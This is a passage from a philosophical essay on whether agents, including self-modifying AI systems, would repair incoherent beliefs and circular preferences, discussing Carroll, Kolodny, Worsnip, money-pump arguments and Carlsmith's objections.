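Lewis Carroll, who was a logician as well as the author of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, published a short dialogue in 1895 that explains why dispositions have to come in somewhere. In *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the Tortoise accepts two premises:

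- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

The Tortoise does not yet accept the conclusion (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks it to accept a further statement (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees, and Achilles writes C in his notebook. But the Tortoise still doesn't accept Z, so Achilles has to ask it to accept another statement (D), that if A, B and C are all true, Z must be true. When the narrator comes back months later, Achilles is still writing. However many statements the Tortoise accepts, it never draws the conclusion, because it lacks the disposition to draw conclusions from premises.

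The same thing happens with action. Suppose a system wants to stop losing money and believes that it can do so only by changing a preference, but has no tendency to act on such combinations of wants and beliefs. If we give it the rule "take the necessary means to your ends" and it accepts the rule, it still needs a tendency to act on the rules it accepts. Adding the rule "act on the rules you accept" doesn't help, because the system would need a tendency to act on that rule too. Likewise, adding "keep your credences coherent" to a system's instructions makes a difference only if the system already tends to follow its instructions. And if the system needs some disposition to act anyway, it could just as well be disposed to take the means to its ends directly.

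Carroll's regress shows that accepting a norm can't just mean believing one more sentence. Korsgaard would agree, since she objects to the rationalists that knowing a truth about what one ought to do need not move anyone. A norm theorist can reply that acceptance consists in how one reasons. In *The Requirements of Rationality*, Hussain (2007) defends what he takes to be our intuitive conception of the role rational requirements have in reasoning, and argues that philosophers have given no good reason to reject it. On an account like this, someone who accepts a norm is disposed to comply with it and also treats their own lapses as mistakes. Treating lapses as mistakes is a real difference between agents, but it is an addition to the disposition, which is already enough for the forecast wherever outcomes are at stake.

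### Kolodny's argument that coherence itself gives no reasons

The philosopher Niko Kolodny doubts that we have any reason to be coherent as such, and he offers another explanation of why we feel that we do. His 2005 paper *Why Be Rational?* considers people who believe they have conclusive reason to do something. Suppose Ana believes she has conclusive reason to see a doctor. It would be irrational of her not to intend to go. Kolodny asks whether that irrationality gives her a reason to intend to go, beyond her reasons for seeing a doctor.

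Kolodny begins with what rationality demands of Ana. Broome would say that it rules out only the combination of believing she has conclusive reason to see a doctor and not intending to see one, so she could comply by giving up the belief. Kolodny answers that Ana can't reason her way to giving it up. She can move from "I have conclusive reason to see a doctor" to intending to see one, but she can't sensibly move from "I don't intend to see a doctor" to "so I must have no reason to". On his view, rationality therefore requires her to form the intention.

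If Ana did have a reason to comply with this demand, then believing that she has conclusive reason to see a doctor would give her a reason to see one, even if she was healthy and the belief was mistaken. Similarly, a man who wrongly believed that he had conclusive reason to jump off a roof would acquire a real reason to jump by believing it. Philosophers call this problem *bootstrapping*. Kolodny takes it to show that rational requirements don't themselves give us reasons to comply.

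He still has to explain why Ana feels pressure to meet the requirement. His explanation, the Transparency Account, is that the pressure comes from the reasons she believes she has. She already believes she has conclusive reason to see a doctor, so from her point of view she needs no further reason to go. A friend who tells her that she'd be irrational not to go is pointing out what follows from her own view of her reasons. If Ana learned that her symptoms were harmless, she would stop believing she had conclusive reason to go, and the pressure would disappear.

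Contradictory beliefs need a further step, because a person can hold them without any belief about reasons. Kolodny argues in his later papers that following reasons tends to produce coherence anyway. Evidence for a proposition is evidence against its negation, so the same body of evidence can't sufficiently support both. Anyone who believes both has at least one belief that their evidence doesn't sufficiently support, and giving up that belief also removes the contradiction. In *Why Be Disposed to Be Coherent?* (2008), Kolodny calls the idea that there are requirements of coherence as such the "Myth of Formal Coherence". He also considers the view, which Broome found plausible about the faculty of rationality, that we have reason to be *disposed* to be coherent even if we have no reason to be coherent in each case. Kolodny is sceptical of that too, because a disposition to follow one's reasons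 already brings most of the coherence we want.

Suppose Marta believes that the last bus home leaves at 11.15, because she read it in a timetable. This week she read a notice at the stop and came to believe that it leaves at 10.40, but she has not noticed the conflict. At dinner a friend asks when she has to leave, and she remembers both times. The timetable is a year old and the notice is dated Monday, so she gives up the belief in the 11.15. She did not need to think that her beliefs ought to be consistent. She wanted to know when the bus left, and the notice was better evidence. If she had cared only about consistency, she could have achieved it just as well by forgetting the notice, and she would have missed her bus.

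### Would a system with beliefs about reasons repair itself?

A system could repair some of its incoherences the way Marta did. Suppose it has credence 0.6 that the next ball from an urn will be red and 0.5 that it won't be. It then learns or recalls that the urn holds six red balls and four black ones. If it believes that the urn's contents are a reason for particular credences, and it adjusts its credences to its reasons, it will lower the 0.5 to 0.4. The two credences then add up to 1 as a by-product, much as Robert's spending came to fit a single price per life because he wanted to save more people.

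To repair itself this way, a system must have beliefs about what its evidence supports, which a chess program doesn't have. It doesn't need to notice that it is incoherent, because it can check each credence against the evidence separately without ever adding them up. It also doesn't need to expect a loss, because the evidence about the urn supports a credence of 0.4 whether or not anyone will bet on the draw. The epistemologist Thomas Kelly has argued that evidence gives people reasons whatever their goals are.

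Kolodny's argument works less well when the evidence permits a range of credences. Suppose the evidence supports nothing more exact than a credence between 0.5 and 0.6 that a certain company will still exist in 2050. It then supports a credence between 0.4 and 0.5 that the company will not. A system with credences of 0.6 and 0.5 is within both ranges, so checking each credence against the evidence will reveal no error, although the two add up to 1.1. One could reply on Kolodny's behalf that the evidence bears on the pair as well as on each credence, since whatever makes 0.6 reasonable for survival also makes 0.5 too high for failure. But a system that reasoned this way would already be comparing its credences with each other, and it is hard to see how that differs from checking them for coherence.

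Preferences raise the same problem. The academic choosing among three contracts prefers A to B and B to C because of rank, but C to A because of salary. Under the Transparency Account, believing that there is good reason for each of these preferences creates no pressure to change them. Pressure arises only if the academic also believes something about how the reasons fit together, for instance that if A is more worth choosing than B, and B than C, then A must be more worth choosing than C.

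Kolodny's critics mostly argue about whether rationality is normative after all. Bridges (2009), in *Rationality, Normativity, and Transparency*, argues that the Transparency Account fails to explain why rationality appears to be normative. Way compares that account with one based on subjective reasons, on which rationality can be normative. These objections could succeed without changing the forecast much. Marta would give up her belief in the 11.15 bus whichever account was true, because all of them allow that people revise their beliefs in light of what they take to be reasons.

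### A false norm can still move a system

Someone who thinks that no norms are true can still make the prediction about self-repair, even if Korsgaard is right that repair depends on accepting a norm. Like the anthropologist predicting which food the villagers will avoid, they only have to expect the system to treat coherence as binding. They can also use Kolodny's explanation, which replaces the norm of coherence with reasons for particular beliefs and intentions. A thorough anti-realist will deny that those reasons exist too, but Marta's belief that the notice was a reason to expect the earlier bus would have had the same effect on her even if there were no reasons.

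The truth of the norm can still matter indirectly, though, if the system investigates it. An anti-realist who expects a very intelligent system to get things right should also expect it to discover that coherence isn't binding. A system able to rewrite itself might then remove its acceptance of the norm, particularly if complying used computing time it wanted for something else. Or it might keep the norm, just as people who decide a code of honour is nonsense can still feel ashamed when they break it. An anti-realist whose forecast relies on the system accepting the norm therefore needs some reason to think the acceptance would survive the system's scrutiny. A forecast based on the outcomes the system wants doesn't have this problem, because the system can want an outcome without believing that it ought to.

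Where the stakes are high, accepting the norm adds little, since an agent that cares only about outcomes will already repair itself when the expected loss, q × L, exceeds the cost, c. If an agent weighs the norm against its other concerns, we can write n for the most it would give up to comply with it when nothing else was at stake. The agent will then make the repair when q × L + n exceeds c. With tickets that return 1,000, the agent with credences 0.6 and 0.5 faced an expected loss of 1 and a repair cost of 5. With n = 6, it corrects its credences, and would do so even on an island where no bettor could reach it. If the repair cost 8, it would leave them uncorrected, even though it accepted the norm.

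An agent could make the repair on the island without accepting coherence as binding. It might want coherence for its own sake, or it might automatically drop conflicting attitudes once it noticed them. The second possibility is close to how Alex Worsnip defines incoherence.

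## The view that noticing an incoherence is enough to undo it

An agent might also repair itself without accepting coherence as a norm or working out what it would gain. Someone who notices that they believe both that their keys are in the car and that they are on the kitchen table will usually drop at least one of these beliefs, without first consulting a rule against contradictions or estimating the harm this one could do. If attitudes in general work like this, self-repair requires little more than self-knowledge, and an AI system that could read its own states might repair incoherent ones almost as soon as it found them.

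### Worsnip's definition

Worsnip turns this idea into a definition in *What is (in)coherence?*. A set of attitudes is incoherent if and only if it is part of having those attitudes that any agent who holds them all is disposed to give up at least one when fully aware of them. The set can include the lack of an attitude, so an agent can also restore coherence by forming the missing attitude.

The disposition has to come from the attitudes themselves. In *What (in)coherence is not*, Fink gives the example of someone who is afraid of becoming obese. When this person notices that they intend to eat sugar and also intend to eat butter, they tend to drop one of the intentions. But the tendency comes from the fear, and the two intentions are coherent.

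The definition describes what agents tend to do and leaves open whether they ought to. An anti-realist, or someone who shares Kolodny's doubts about requirements of coherence, could therefore accept the definition.

Worsnip's clearest case concerns ends and means. You know your friend's partner is cheating on her, and you intend to be the one who tells her. You believe today is your last chance and that phoning is the only way to do it, but you don't intend to phone.

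It is easy to get into this position if you never think about all of it at once. The call would be awkward, so whenever you remember that you intend to tell her, you avoid thinking about the phone. If you did think about it all at once, and announced that you fully intend to tell her, that phoning today is the only way, and that you have no intention of phoning, you would sound as if you were joking. Worsnip explains this by saying that you no longer count as intending to tell her. You may still wish that you would, because people can wish for things they know they are doing nothing to bring about. Intentions differ from wishes partly because, when you see that an intention requires a further step, you tend either to intend that step or to give up the intention.

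Fink points out that there is no conflict if you expect the step to happen whether or not you intend it, as Broome's woman expected to be awake at 6.00 anyway. *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability* (2023) adds that a conflict also requires you to believe that you need to form the intention now. So a system with a long-term goal could notice that it does not yet intend to take a necessary step and coherently leave things as they are, provided it expects to form the intention later.

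### What the agent has to be aware of

Worsnip calls his awareness condition full transparency. The agent must know, and explicitly and consciously believe, that it has each of the attitudes. It must also not be deceiving itself or keeping the attitudes in separate compartments of its mind. But it doesn't have to know that the attitudes conflict, or that any requirement forbids them.

A system that can read its own states doesn't automatically meet this condition. Suppose one table in its memory lists a credence of 0.6 in p, and another lists 0.5 in not-p. Until the system reads both entries and takes them to be its own credences, it isn't aware of them in Worsnip's sense, and it may keep them indefinitely. Once it is aware of them, it should tend to change one if they are incoherent by his definition, even if it doesn't know the probability axioms. The word "consciously" is harder to apply.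 If it implies experience, the account can't be used to predict anything about a system that has none. A more useful reading for forecasting is that the system is using these beliefs in its current reasoning.

People can fail to notice an incoherence even when they look for one. In *Coherence as Competence*, Lasonen-Aarnio (2021) describes Ace, who believes both p and not-p but is convinced that he doesn't believe not-p. However carefully he surveys his beliefs, he finds no contradiction. She thinks people can be in almost any kind of mental state without being in a position to know it. A system that could inspect its own memory would have an advantage over Ace, but the numbers stored there may not be labelled as credences or preferences. The system would need a correct theory of which internal states play those roles, and Ngo's comparison with health points suggests that nobody has one yet.

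An agent can also avoid examining its own beliefs. Worsnip's character Fabian believes that he is extremely attractive to most women. When he thinks about it, he is inclined to admit that his evidence is poor, but then he takes his sports car out, turns up the stereo and soon stops thinking about it, so he keeps the belief. Nothing in Worsnip's account implies that Fabian will ever face the evidence, and it likewise gives no reason to expect a self-modifying system to search for its own conflicts. Something else has to start the search, such as the savings that Omohundro expected or a routine that engineers built in.

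Some states disappear when the agent becomes aware of them. If you intend to fix your car but have no belief about whether you intend to, becoming aware of this gives you the missing belief. Fink concludes that the account can't be used to determine whether such combinations are coherent. Loosening the condition, so that awareness no longer requires belief, would make the problem worse. An agent would then be incoherent whenever it had an attitude without believing that it had it, and each belief it added would require another. This is a serious problem for a general definition of incoherence. It matters less for predicting repairs, because an agent can know about its circular preferences while it still has them.

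### Circular preferences and mismatched credences

Worsnip's example of circular preferences is a philosopher deciding how to spend Saturday. He prefers working on an article to volunteering at a homeless shelter, because the article is important and he can stay in his pyjamas. He prefers volunteering to watching television, because choosing television seems callous. But he is tired, so he prefers television to the article. He can keep all three preferences as long as he compares only two options at a time. Worsnip expects him to feel pressure to change something once he has all three in mind. If the philosopher feels none, Worsnip concludes that he never had all-things-considered preferences, only desires that favoured each option in some respect.

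The strength of this pressure probably depends on what preferences are. *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability* treats preferring one thing to another as believing that it is better, all things considered. No ranking of the three options could make all of the philosopher's beliefs true, so they conflict about as plainly as believing p and believing not-p. But the academic with three job offers may go by rank in some comparisons and by salary in others, and could know this without seeing anything to correct. Kiesewetter, in *Review of Fitting Things Together*, doubts that we should put much weight on the intuition that circular preferences are irrational when they don't rest on judgements about what is better. The account therefore supports a firmer prediction about a system that judges which options are better than about one that only chooses between them.

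Worsnip leaves open whether the probability axioms are genuine requirements of coherence. Some philosophers think that having credence 0.6 in p is just believing that p has a probability of 0.6. In that case, credences of 0.6 in p and 0.5 in not-p are beliefs that can't both be true. Others think that credences are more accurate the closer they are to 1 for truths and to 0 for falsehoods. One common measure of inaccuracy adds up the squares of the distances from these values. Credences of 0.6 and 0.5 score 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41 if p is true and 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61 if p is false. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45 score 0.405 and 0.605, so they are more accurate either way. But the improvement is only 0.005, and an agent could have both of its original credences clearly in mind without noticing that others would be more accurate.

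Larger sets of credences are a problem for Worsnip's account. An agent could know each of its thousand credences and still need a long calculation to find out whether they fit together. Full transparency, as he defines it, doesn't include awareness of the conflict. So either the agent would tend to start revising before it had found anything wrong, which is hard to believe, or the thousand credences aren't incoherent in his sense.

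Even simple mismatches can persist after people notice them. In *Structural Rationality and the Property of Coherence*, Daoust (2023) tests the account against a 1983 experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Participants read about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination. They then judged whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more likely than the first, because it includes being a bank teller, but over 80% of participants ranked it higher, even when asked to compare only those two statements. In later studies, many people made the same mistake just after training in probability.

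Daoust finds it implausible that all these people were unaware of their own judgements. Worsnip could reply that breaking this rule isn't incoherent, but Daoust says his account would then no longer capture what philosophers have usually meant by structural rationality. Whether or not breaking the rule is incoherent, we can't predict that people will repair such credences once they notice them, since people can evidently hold them together without revising them.

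Starker conflicts can persist too. Worsnip accepts that people can clearly believe they ought to give most of their earnings to charity and yet have no intention of doing so. He suggests that incoherence comes in degrees, and that the weaker dispositions to resolve it sometimes fail. Lasonen-Aarnio describes Di, who has concluded after careful study that some contradictions are true. In one such case, Di believes both p and not-p and sees no reason to give up either. Similarly, a system convinced that circular preferences are sometimes reasonable might keep its own. Kiesewetter mentions that it can seem rational to delay adjusting incoherent attitudes, so a busy system might know about a conflict for some time before addressing it.

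### Whether the prediction could turn out false

Worsnip finds it hard to make sense of the claim that someone like Di knowingly believes both p and not-p. He could likewise say that any agent that seems to keep incoherent attitudes knowingly either isn't fully aware of them or doesn't really have them. But if he always says this, the claim that agents tend to repair the incoherences they notice becomes true by definition, and no observation could count against it.

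A trading program could print out its three circular preferences, describe them correctly, and still pay a cent for every swap. By Worsnip's definition, these were probably never preferences. But the program would still be losing money, and the definition wouldn't help its owner predict whether it would stop.

Worsnip replies that every theory of belief rules out some cases in this way. Any theory that sets a condition for believing something implies that a person who sincerely claims to believe it, but doesn't meet the condition, is mistaken. He says his claims are part of an account of what beliefs and intentions are, not empirical predictions made from an armchair. This is a fair defence of the definition, but it abandons the prediction that people who notice an incoherence will undo it.

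His treatment of the reluctant giver suggests a better reply. He allows that we can attribute a judgement to someone who doesn't act on it if there are enough other signs of it. Suppose a scheduling program has been organising a meeting for Thursday. It has reserved a room, invited people and reminded those who didn't answer, which is good evidence that it intends the meeting to happen. We then make it aware that it must order a key by noon and that it has no plan to order one. If it orders the key or cancels the meeting, the prediction succeeds. If it does neither and keeps sending reminders, the prediction fails, because the intention still explains most of what the program does. This makes the prediction testable, but turns it into a claim about what usually happens.

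*Coherence as Joint Satisfiability* raises a different objection, about why people revise their attitudes. When people realise that two of their beliefs can't both be true, they reason about which one to change. They don't just find a belief gone, in the way that the thought of snow brings Christmas to mind. If people revise because they recognise an incoherence, Worsnip can't use the revision to explain what incoherence is. The paper proposes instead that attitudes are incoherent when they couldn't all be satisfied, with the beliefs true and the intentions carried out, unless the agent's attitudes changed. Fink (2023), in *The Essence of Structural Irrationality*, similarly argues that incoherent attitudes can't all succeed together.

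These proposals bring repair by noticing closer to the outcome-based view. If you decide to phone your friend because you see that otherwise you won't tell her, you are acting for the sake of an outcome you want. Contradictory beliefs better support the idea that noticing can work on its own, because an agent can drop one simply on seeing that the evidence is against it, as Marta did with the 11.15 bus.

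Neta (2014), in *Coherence*, argues that any correct account of the coherence that rationality requires must appeal to rationality itself. Even if he is right about the definition, an agent could drop a contradictory belief without having any concept of rationality.

### Coherence as a condition for having beliefs at all

Worsnip's account is a version of an older idea, associated with the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, that we can interpret something as having beliefs and desires only by assuming that it is roughly rational. An observer relies on this assumption when inferring credences from bets. When a man who intends to drink a beer walks to the fridge, we rely on the same assumption to conclude that he believes there is beer in it. But we don't have to assume that he has good reasons for what he thinks or does. He may have forgotten that he drank the last beer yesterday,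 and perhaps he ought to be at a child support hearing. Worsnip claims only that interpreters must assume people are disposed to be coherent when they are aware of their attitudes.

Here the interpreter applies the norm of coherence. If engineers identify a system's preferences by looking for the set that makes the best sense of its choices, they will tend to find the system fairly coherent. This isn't evidence that the system has repaired any incoherence. Engineers can still find some attitudes that don't fit, as long as most of them do, but finding them doesn't show whether they will change.

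If a system's behaviour made no sense as a whole, it would have no preferences or beliefs to repair. Some current systems may be in this position, since the philosopher Simon Goldstein has doubted whether language models have beliefs. Developers might train such a system until its behaviour made sense as the pursuit of a goal. It would then have become coherent while acquiring preferences, without noticing that anything was wrong.

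## Whether an incoherent agent can count repair as a gain

An agent that finds that its preferences are circular has only those preferences to use in deciding whether to change them. Robert, the hospital administrator, could judge each change to his budget by his constant aim of saving lives, but an agent whose preferences conflict has no such aim. The outcome-based view predicts that the agent will repair itself because it expects to gain, but it may have no consistent way to tell a gain from a loss.

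### Three cents lost or three improvements bought

The agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A paid three cents in trades to get back to A. An onlooker would say that it lost the three cents for nothing, but by its own preferences it bought three improvements for a cent each. In the money-pump argument, the three cents are a reason for the agent to reform and the three improvements don't count. It is not obvious why the agent should accept that.

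The problem can spread to things outside the circle. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, so it will swap one for the other in either direction. Economists draw this as an indifference curve, a line through all the combinations of apples and dollars that the agent finds equally good. A coherent agent's curves never cross, but if this agent is also indifferent between an apple and $2, it has two sets of curves that cross each other. It can then buy two apples for $1 each and sell one for $2, which leaves it with an extra apple and the same amount of money. It can also buy one apple for $2 and sell two for $1 each, which leaves it with one apple fewer and the same amount of money. The agent is indifferent to every step in both sequences.

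It can reach any other combination in the same way. If it buys an apple for $1 *m* times and sells an apple for $2 *n* times, its holdings change by *m* − *n* apples and 2*n* − *m* dollars. To gain *x* apples and *y* dollars, it needs *n* = *x* + *y* and *m* = 2*x* + *y*, where a negative number means making the swap in the other direction. So if indifference carries over from each step to the next, the agent is indifferent between all combinations of apples and dollars. The problem extends to other goods, since a loaf of bread that it values at $2 is worth two apples at $1 each or one apple at $2.

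An incoherent agent could count a repair as a gain, but by a different chain of swaps it could count the same repair as a loss, or count becoming even less coherent as a gain. Contradictions cause a similar problem in classical logic, where every statement follows from them.

But people who hold a few contradictory beliefs don't go on to believe everything, and people with slightly inconsistent prices still care whether they lose their savings, because they don't follow the chains that far. The agent with the apples also directly prefers two apples to one, and if it trusts that preference more than a chain of swaps, it will regard losing an apple as a loss. So the crossing curves show that an incoherent agent's attitudes can support opposite verdicts on a repair, depending on which comparisons it makes.

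### The circle returns among policies

An agent might hope to escape by choosing one policy for all the trades instead of deciding on each separately. Suppose it knows the three offers in advance and can commit to accepting a certain number of them. A cent or two is too little to change how it ranks A, B and C.

| Number of trades | What it ends up with | Policies it likes less |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 2 trades, 3 trades |
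| 1 | C, less one cent | 0 trades, 3 trades |
| 2 | B, less two cents | 1 trade |
| 3 | A, less three cents | 2 trades |

The agent prefers one trade to none, two to one, and three to two, but it also prefers none to three, so whichever policy it considers, it prefers another.

The comparison between making no trades and making three does look decisive, because both leave the agent with A and three trades cost it three cents. Thoma (2024), in *Preferences*, describes a choice rule that uses this comparison. The political scientist Nicholas Miller introduced the rule in 1980 while studying tournaments and majority voting. The rule excludes an option as "covered" if the agent prefers some other option both to that option and to everything that option beats. Making no trades covers making three, because the agent prefers making no trades both to making three and to making two, which is the only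 policy that making three beats.

The rule excludes no other policy. The agent still prefers one trade to none, two to one, and none to two. It also can't choose by counting how many of the others each policy beats, since each now beats exactly one.

The agent that looked ahead stopped at C, after one trade, only because it knew that it wouldn't stop at B after two. An agent that can rewrite itself could remove the temptation to go on trading, so it could stop at B. It prefers stopping at B to stopping at C, keeping A to stopping at B, and stopping at C to keeping A. Being able to change itself therefore leaves the agent with no reason to choose any particular policy, because whichever one it considers, it prefers another.

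### A motive to change, but into what?

The agent can break the circle by reversing just one of its three preferences:

- If it stops preferring C to A, it ranks A first, then B, then C. It refuses every trade and keeps A.
- If it stops preferring B to C, it ranks C first, then A, then B. It makes one trade and stops with C.
- If it stops preferring A to B, it ranks B first, then C, then A. It makes two trades and stops with B.

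These are the same three policies that remained after the agent ruled out making all three trades, so it can't rank the repairs consistently either. It would even rather stay as it is and lose the three cents than become the agent that stops with B, because it prefers A less three cents to B less two cents.

The agent therefore has a motive to avoid paying three cents to get A back, but no motive to choose any particular replacement for its present ordering. If it first thinks of the repair that keeps A, it will compare that with its present state and make the change. It will then no longer prefer C to A, so it will have no wish to make another repair. If it first thinks of the repair that stops with B, it will decline. The preferences it ends up with may therefore depend on the order in which it thinks of the repairs.

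The agent could also avoid the loss without changing its preferences, by resolving never to make the last trade. Bales (2017), in *Expanding the bounds of rationality*, argues that when an agent falls prey to a money pump, we should by default condemn its way of deciding rather than its preferences.

An online essay, *One path to coherence*, states the objection in general terms. If the agent's preferences contained a correct way to resolve the circle, it wouldn't have had the circle in the first place. The essay then suggests a repair that leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged. The agent stops caring about A, B and C and instead cares about giving certain responses to certain offers. It still pays a cent for every swap, but it now has a utility function that this behaviour maximizes.

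This resembles the driver who learns to love driving in circles, which Grace thought an unlikely way for a creature to reform. *One path to coherence* agrees that it would be hard for people, because their preferences about the world are so connected that changing one would change others. But it might be easy for a model that developers have trained only to predict, since such a model's preferences, if it has any, would mostly concern its own outputs. The essay adds that agents of this kind would keep losing resources, so agents that became coherent in less wasteful ways would end up controlling more of their environment. Competition can thus favour one ordering over another even if no agent had a reason to prefer it.

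### The successor that pays for the wrong thing

An AI that trains its own replacement would face the same difficulty. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) describes an AI that has our agent's circular preferences and wants to build a successor without them. The successor must lack at least one of its maker's preferences. Suppose the maker prefers C to A but the successor prefers A to C. The successor will then pay to exchange C for A, which the maker will regard as spending money to make things worse. The same problem arises whichever preference the maker leaves out.

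Bales notes that this assumes the maker cares about outcomes regardless of who brings them about or benefits from them. A maker that wanted C only for itself might not mind if its successor gave C up. This exception does little to help an agent that rewrites itself, because that agent will itself end up with A.

How much the maker has to lose depends on which choices the successor will face. If the successor will have to choose between A and C once, and between the other pairs hundreds of times, then leaving out the preference for C over A will disappoint the maker only once. The maker could choose a repair by counting the disappointments it expects from each. But it would have to assume that a disappointment over A and C is no worse than one over B and C, and it can't determine that from its three preferences.

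### Carlsmith on what repair costs

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith came to similar doubts through ethics. In an essay on why ethical anti-realists should do ethics, he asks why people who don't believe in ethical truths should look for general principles and revise their intuitions to fit, rather than just do whatever seems right in each case. One common answer is that inconsistent values make a person vulnerable to money pumps. Carlsmith says he used to like this argument a lot but now likes it less.

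His main example is a circle that many people find in their own views. It begins with a utopia of a few billion very happy people. In a second, larger world, those people are even happier, and there are also a huge number of newcomers whose lives are just worth living. This seems better than the utopia, since the original people gain and the newcomers have lives worth having. A third world has the same population as the second, but everyone is equally well off, and both total and average well-being are higher. That seems better again. But if there are enough newcomers, everyone's life in the third world is only just worth living, and many people are sure that this world is worse than the utopia. Philosophers call the claim that it is better the repugnant conclusion. Someone who holds all three views would pay to go from the utopia to the second world, then to the third, and then back to the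 utopia.

People who use money pumps to argue for coherence often say that this person loses nothing by becoming coherent, because they could have stayed in the utopia and kept the money. Carlsmith replies that staying there means turning down a change that would have been good for everyone. Stopping at the larger world means rejecting a fairer one with more well-being, and stopping at the equal world means giving up the utopia. The person cared about each of these things, and if they care about them more than the money, saving the money gives them little reason to change. Flipping a coin would be less arbitrary, but they would still lose something they care about.

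Carlsmith's point, in terms of the test of stakes, is that *c*, what the agent gives up to make the repair, includes the preference it loses. This loss may be tiny for someone whose circular preferences concern pizza toppings, but it is much larger for someone deciding what kind of world to create.

Carlsmith's other objection is that the money-pump argument seems to imply a gain in utility, but an agent with circular preferences has no utility function. If the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, a function representing those preferences would have to make the utility of A greater than itself. Any figure for the gain must therefore come from the utility function of some coherent agent that this one might become.

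Asking whether it will be glad afterwards doesn't help the agent either, because an agent that ranks A first will be glad to have kept A, just as one that ranks C first will be glad to have bought C. Carlsmith says that what counts as winning depends on one's values, so advice to change them in order to win makes sense only if some other values stay fixed. Most replies to his objection are attempts to find those other values.

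### Money and the reasons behind a preference

The simplest candidate is our agent's preference for money. It always prefers more money when nothing else is different, and this preference isn't part of the circle. Given this preference, paying three cents to get A back counts as a loss. This doesn't bring in a norm, because wanting more money is just another preference about outcomes.

If the agent also puts a price on each of its preferences, it can compare their strength. Suppose it would pay up to 50 cents to have C instead of A, 25 cents to have B instead of C, and 15 cents to have A instead of B. Its weakest preference is for A over B. If it gives that one up, it ranks B first, then C, then A.

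But it could instead reduce all three prices by the same amount until they add up to zero, as they would in a coherent agent, because going round the circle brings the agent back to where it started. The prices now add up to 90 cents, so it would take 30 cents off each. That leaves C worth 20 cents more than A, B worth 5 cents less than C, and A worth 15 cents less than B. The agent then ranks C first, B second, and A third.

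Both methods are reasonable, and they lead to different agents. The prices measure how strongly the agent prefers one thing to another, but they don't determine how to resolve the conflict. The agent's designers could give it a method, or it might acquire one by accident in training. The agent would need to follow the method but wouldn't need to regard it as correct.

Thoma suggests looking at the attitudes behind an agent's preferences. She argues that a preference between two options usually comes near the end of deliberation and sums up the agent's attitudes to the options' features, such as how painful or well paid they are. This summary can be mistaken by the agent's own standards, and the agent can then correct it by checking it against what it cares about.

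The academic with three job offers could do this. Each step down in rank pays $500 more. Suppose the academic values each step up at some dollar amount, and the two amounts add up. Since the academic prefers the full professorship to the associate one, and the associate to the assistant, each step up must be worth more than $500. Together they must be worth more than $1,000, so the academic ought to prefer the full professorship to the assistant one, but doesn't. At least one of the preferences therefore misrepresents what the academic cares about. If the academic decides on reflection that each step is worth $700, the full professorship comes first, whereas at $300 a step the assistant professorship does.

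I think this is the best reply to the objection where it applies, because it explains how the agent can see the repair as a gain and how it can know which repair to make. The agent needs no norm of coherence. It only has to treat its preferences as estimates of something else and correct them when they are wrong, much as Samuel's checkers program corrected its quick formula by searching ahead. But the academic may have no settled view about what a step in rank is worth, in which case reflection will reveal the conflict without resolving it.

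Some circular preferences persist even when the underlying attitudes are clear. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body and has an off setting and a thousand others. Each week he may turn it up by one setting for a large payment, but he can never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each week he would rather take the money. Yet he would rather leave the device off than end up rich and in agony at the top setting.

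Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, agrees with Quinn that telling the self-torturer to get better preferences misses the point. The question was what he should do with the preferences he has, which he may be unable to change. A system that can rewrite itself could change its preferences, but it would still have to decide at which setting the new ones should make it stop.

Thoma thinks Miller's rule gives the man much of the answer. A low setting with a fair amount of money covers the settings that involve torture, so the rule excludes them. He still has no reason to stop at 40 rather than 41, but an agent that can't choose between very similar repairs loses little by picking one at random. The person choosing between a utopia and a vast population of barely happy people can't dismiss the choice so easily.

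### A conflict in one corner

The agent's preferences might conflict only about A, B and C and be coherent about everything else. If it also wants to stock a library, for example, paying for swaps leaves it less money for books. The money pump is therefore a loss, judged by what the agent wants for the library.

This reply works only if the conflict doesn't spread. In the apple case, it spread to bread as soon as the agent used dollars to work out how many apples a loaf was worth. An agent could prevent this by refusing to trade certain things for others, as people sometimes refuse to put a price on what they hold sacred. But if it never spends money on A, B or C, its circular preferences among them can't cost the library anything, and it has no reason to repair them for the library's sake. So the reply requires an agent that spends money on A, B and C but never lets those purchases influence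 what it thinks a book is worth.

Such an agent only needs to defer to its coherent preferences, not to accept a norm. It can also use them to choose among the repairs if A, B and C have different effects on what those preferences concern. For example, an academic who badly wants to pay off a loan has a reason to take the job with the highest salary. But if it makes no difference to the library whether the agent has A, B or C, its wish to stock the library gives it a reason to choose whatever stops the payments most cheaply, which may not be a repair.

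### Bargaining between parts

Many anti-realists Carlsmith knows prefer to think of an incoherent person as several smaller agents that waste resources by working against each other. On this view, the person becomes coherent when these agents reach a settlement that leaves each of them better off. Grace's couple arguing in the parked car were in this position.

Every part of our agent can agree that keeping A for nothing is better than paying three cents to get it back. Beyond that, Carlsmith doubts that the parts have enough structure to bargain. A preference for A over B is only a disposition to choose A when the choice is between A and B. It implies nothing about C or about what would make up for getting B.

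Suppose each of the three parts ranks all three options. One ranks A first, then B, then C. Another ranks B first, then C, then A, and the third ranks C first, then A, then B. Each ranking is coherent. But if the parts vote, two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority has the same circular preferences as before. Bales points out that company boards can get into this position too.

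To do better than voting, the parts need to know how much each of them cares and what will happen if they fail to agree. Even then, if they all care equally, the fairest settlement may be to take turns or draw lots, neither of which ranks A, B and C.

People who make a bargain usually rely on a norm of keeping promises. An agent that can rewrite itself wouldn't need such a norm, because it could build the settlement into its preferences so that no part can go back on it. But bargaining assumes that the incoherent agent is made of coherent parts, and Carlsmith's objection was about an agent without coherent parts.

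### Wanting to be coherent

An agent might also just want its preferences to fit together. Carlsmith finds something like this in a passage by Nate Soares, who works on AI safety. Soares says he cares more about the people close to him but disapproves of caring more about some people because of a coincidence of time and place. He adds that "when I look upon myself and find inconsistencies, I care about resolving them".

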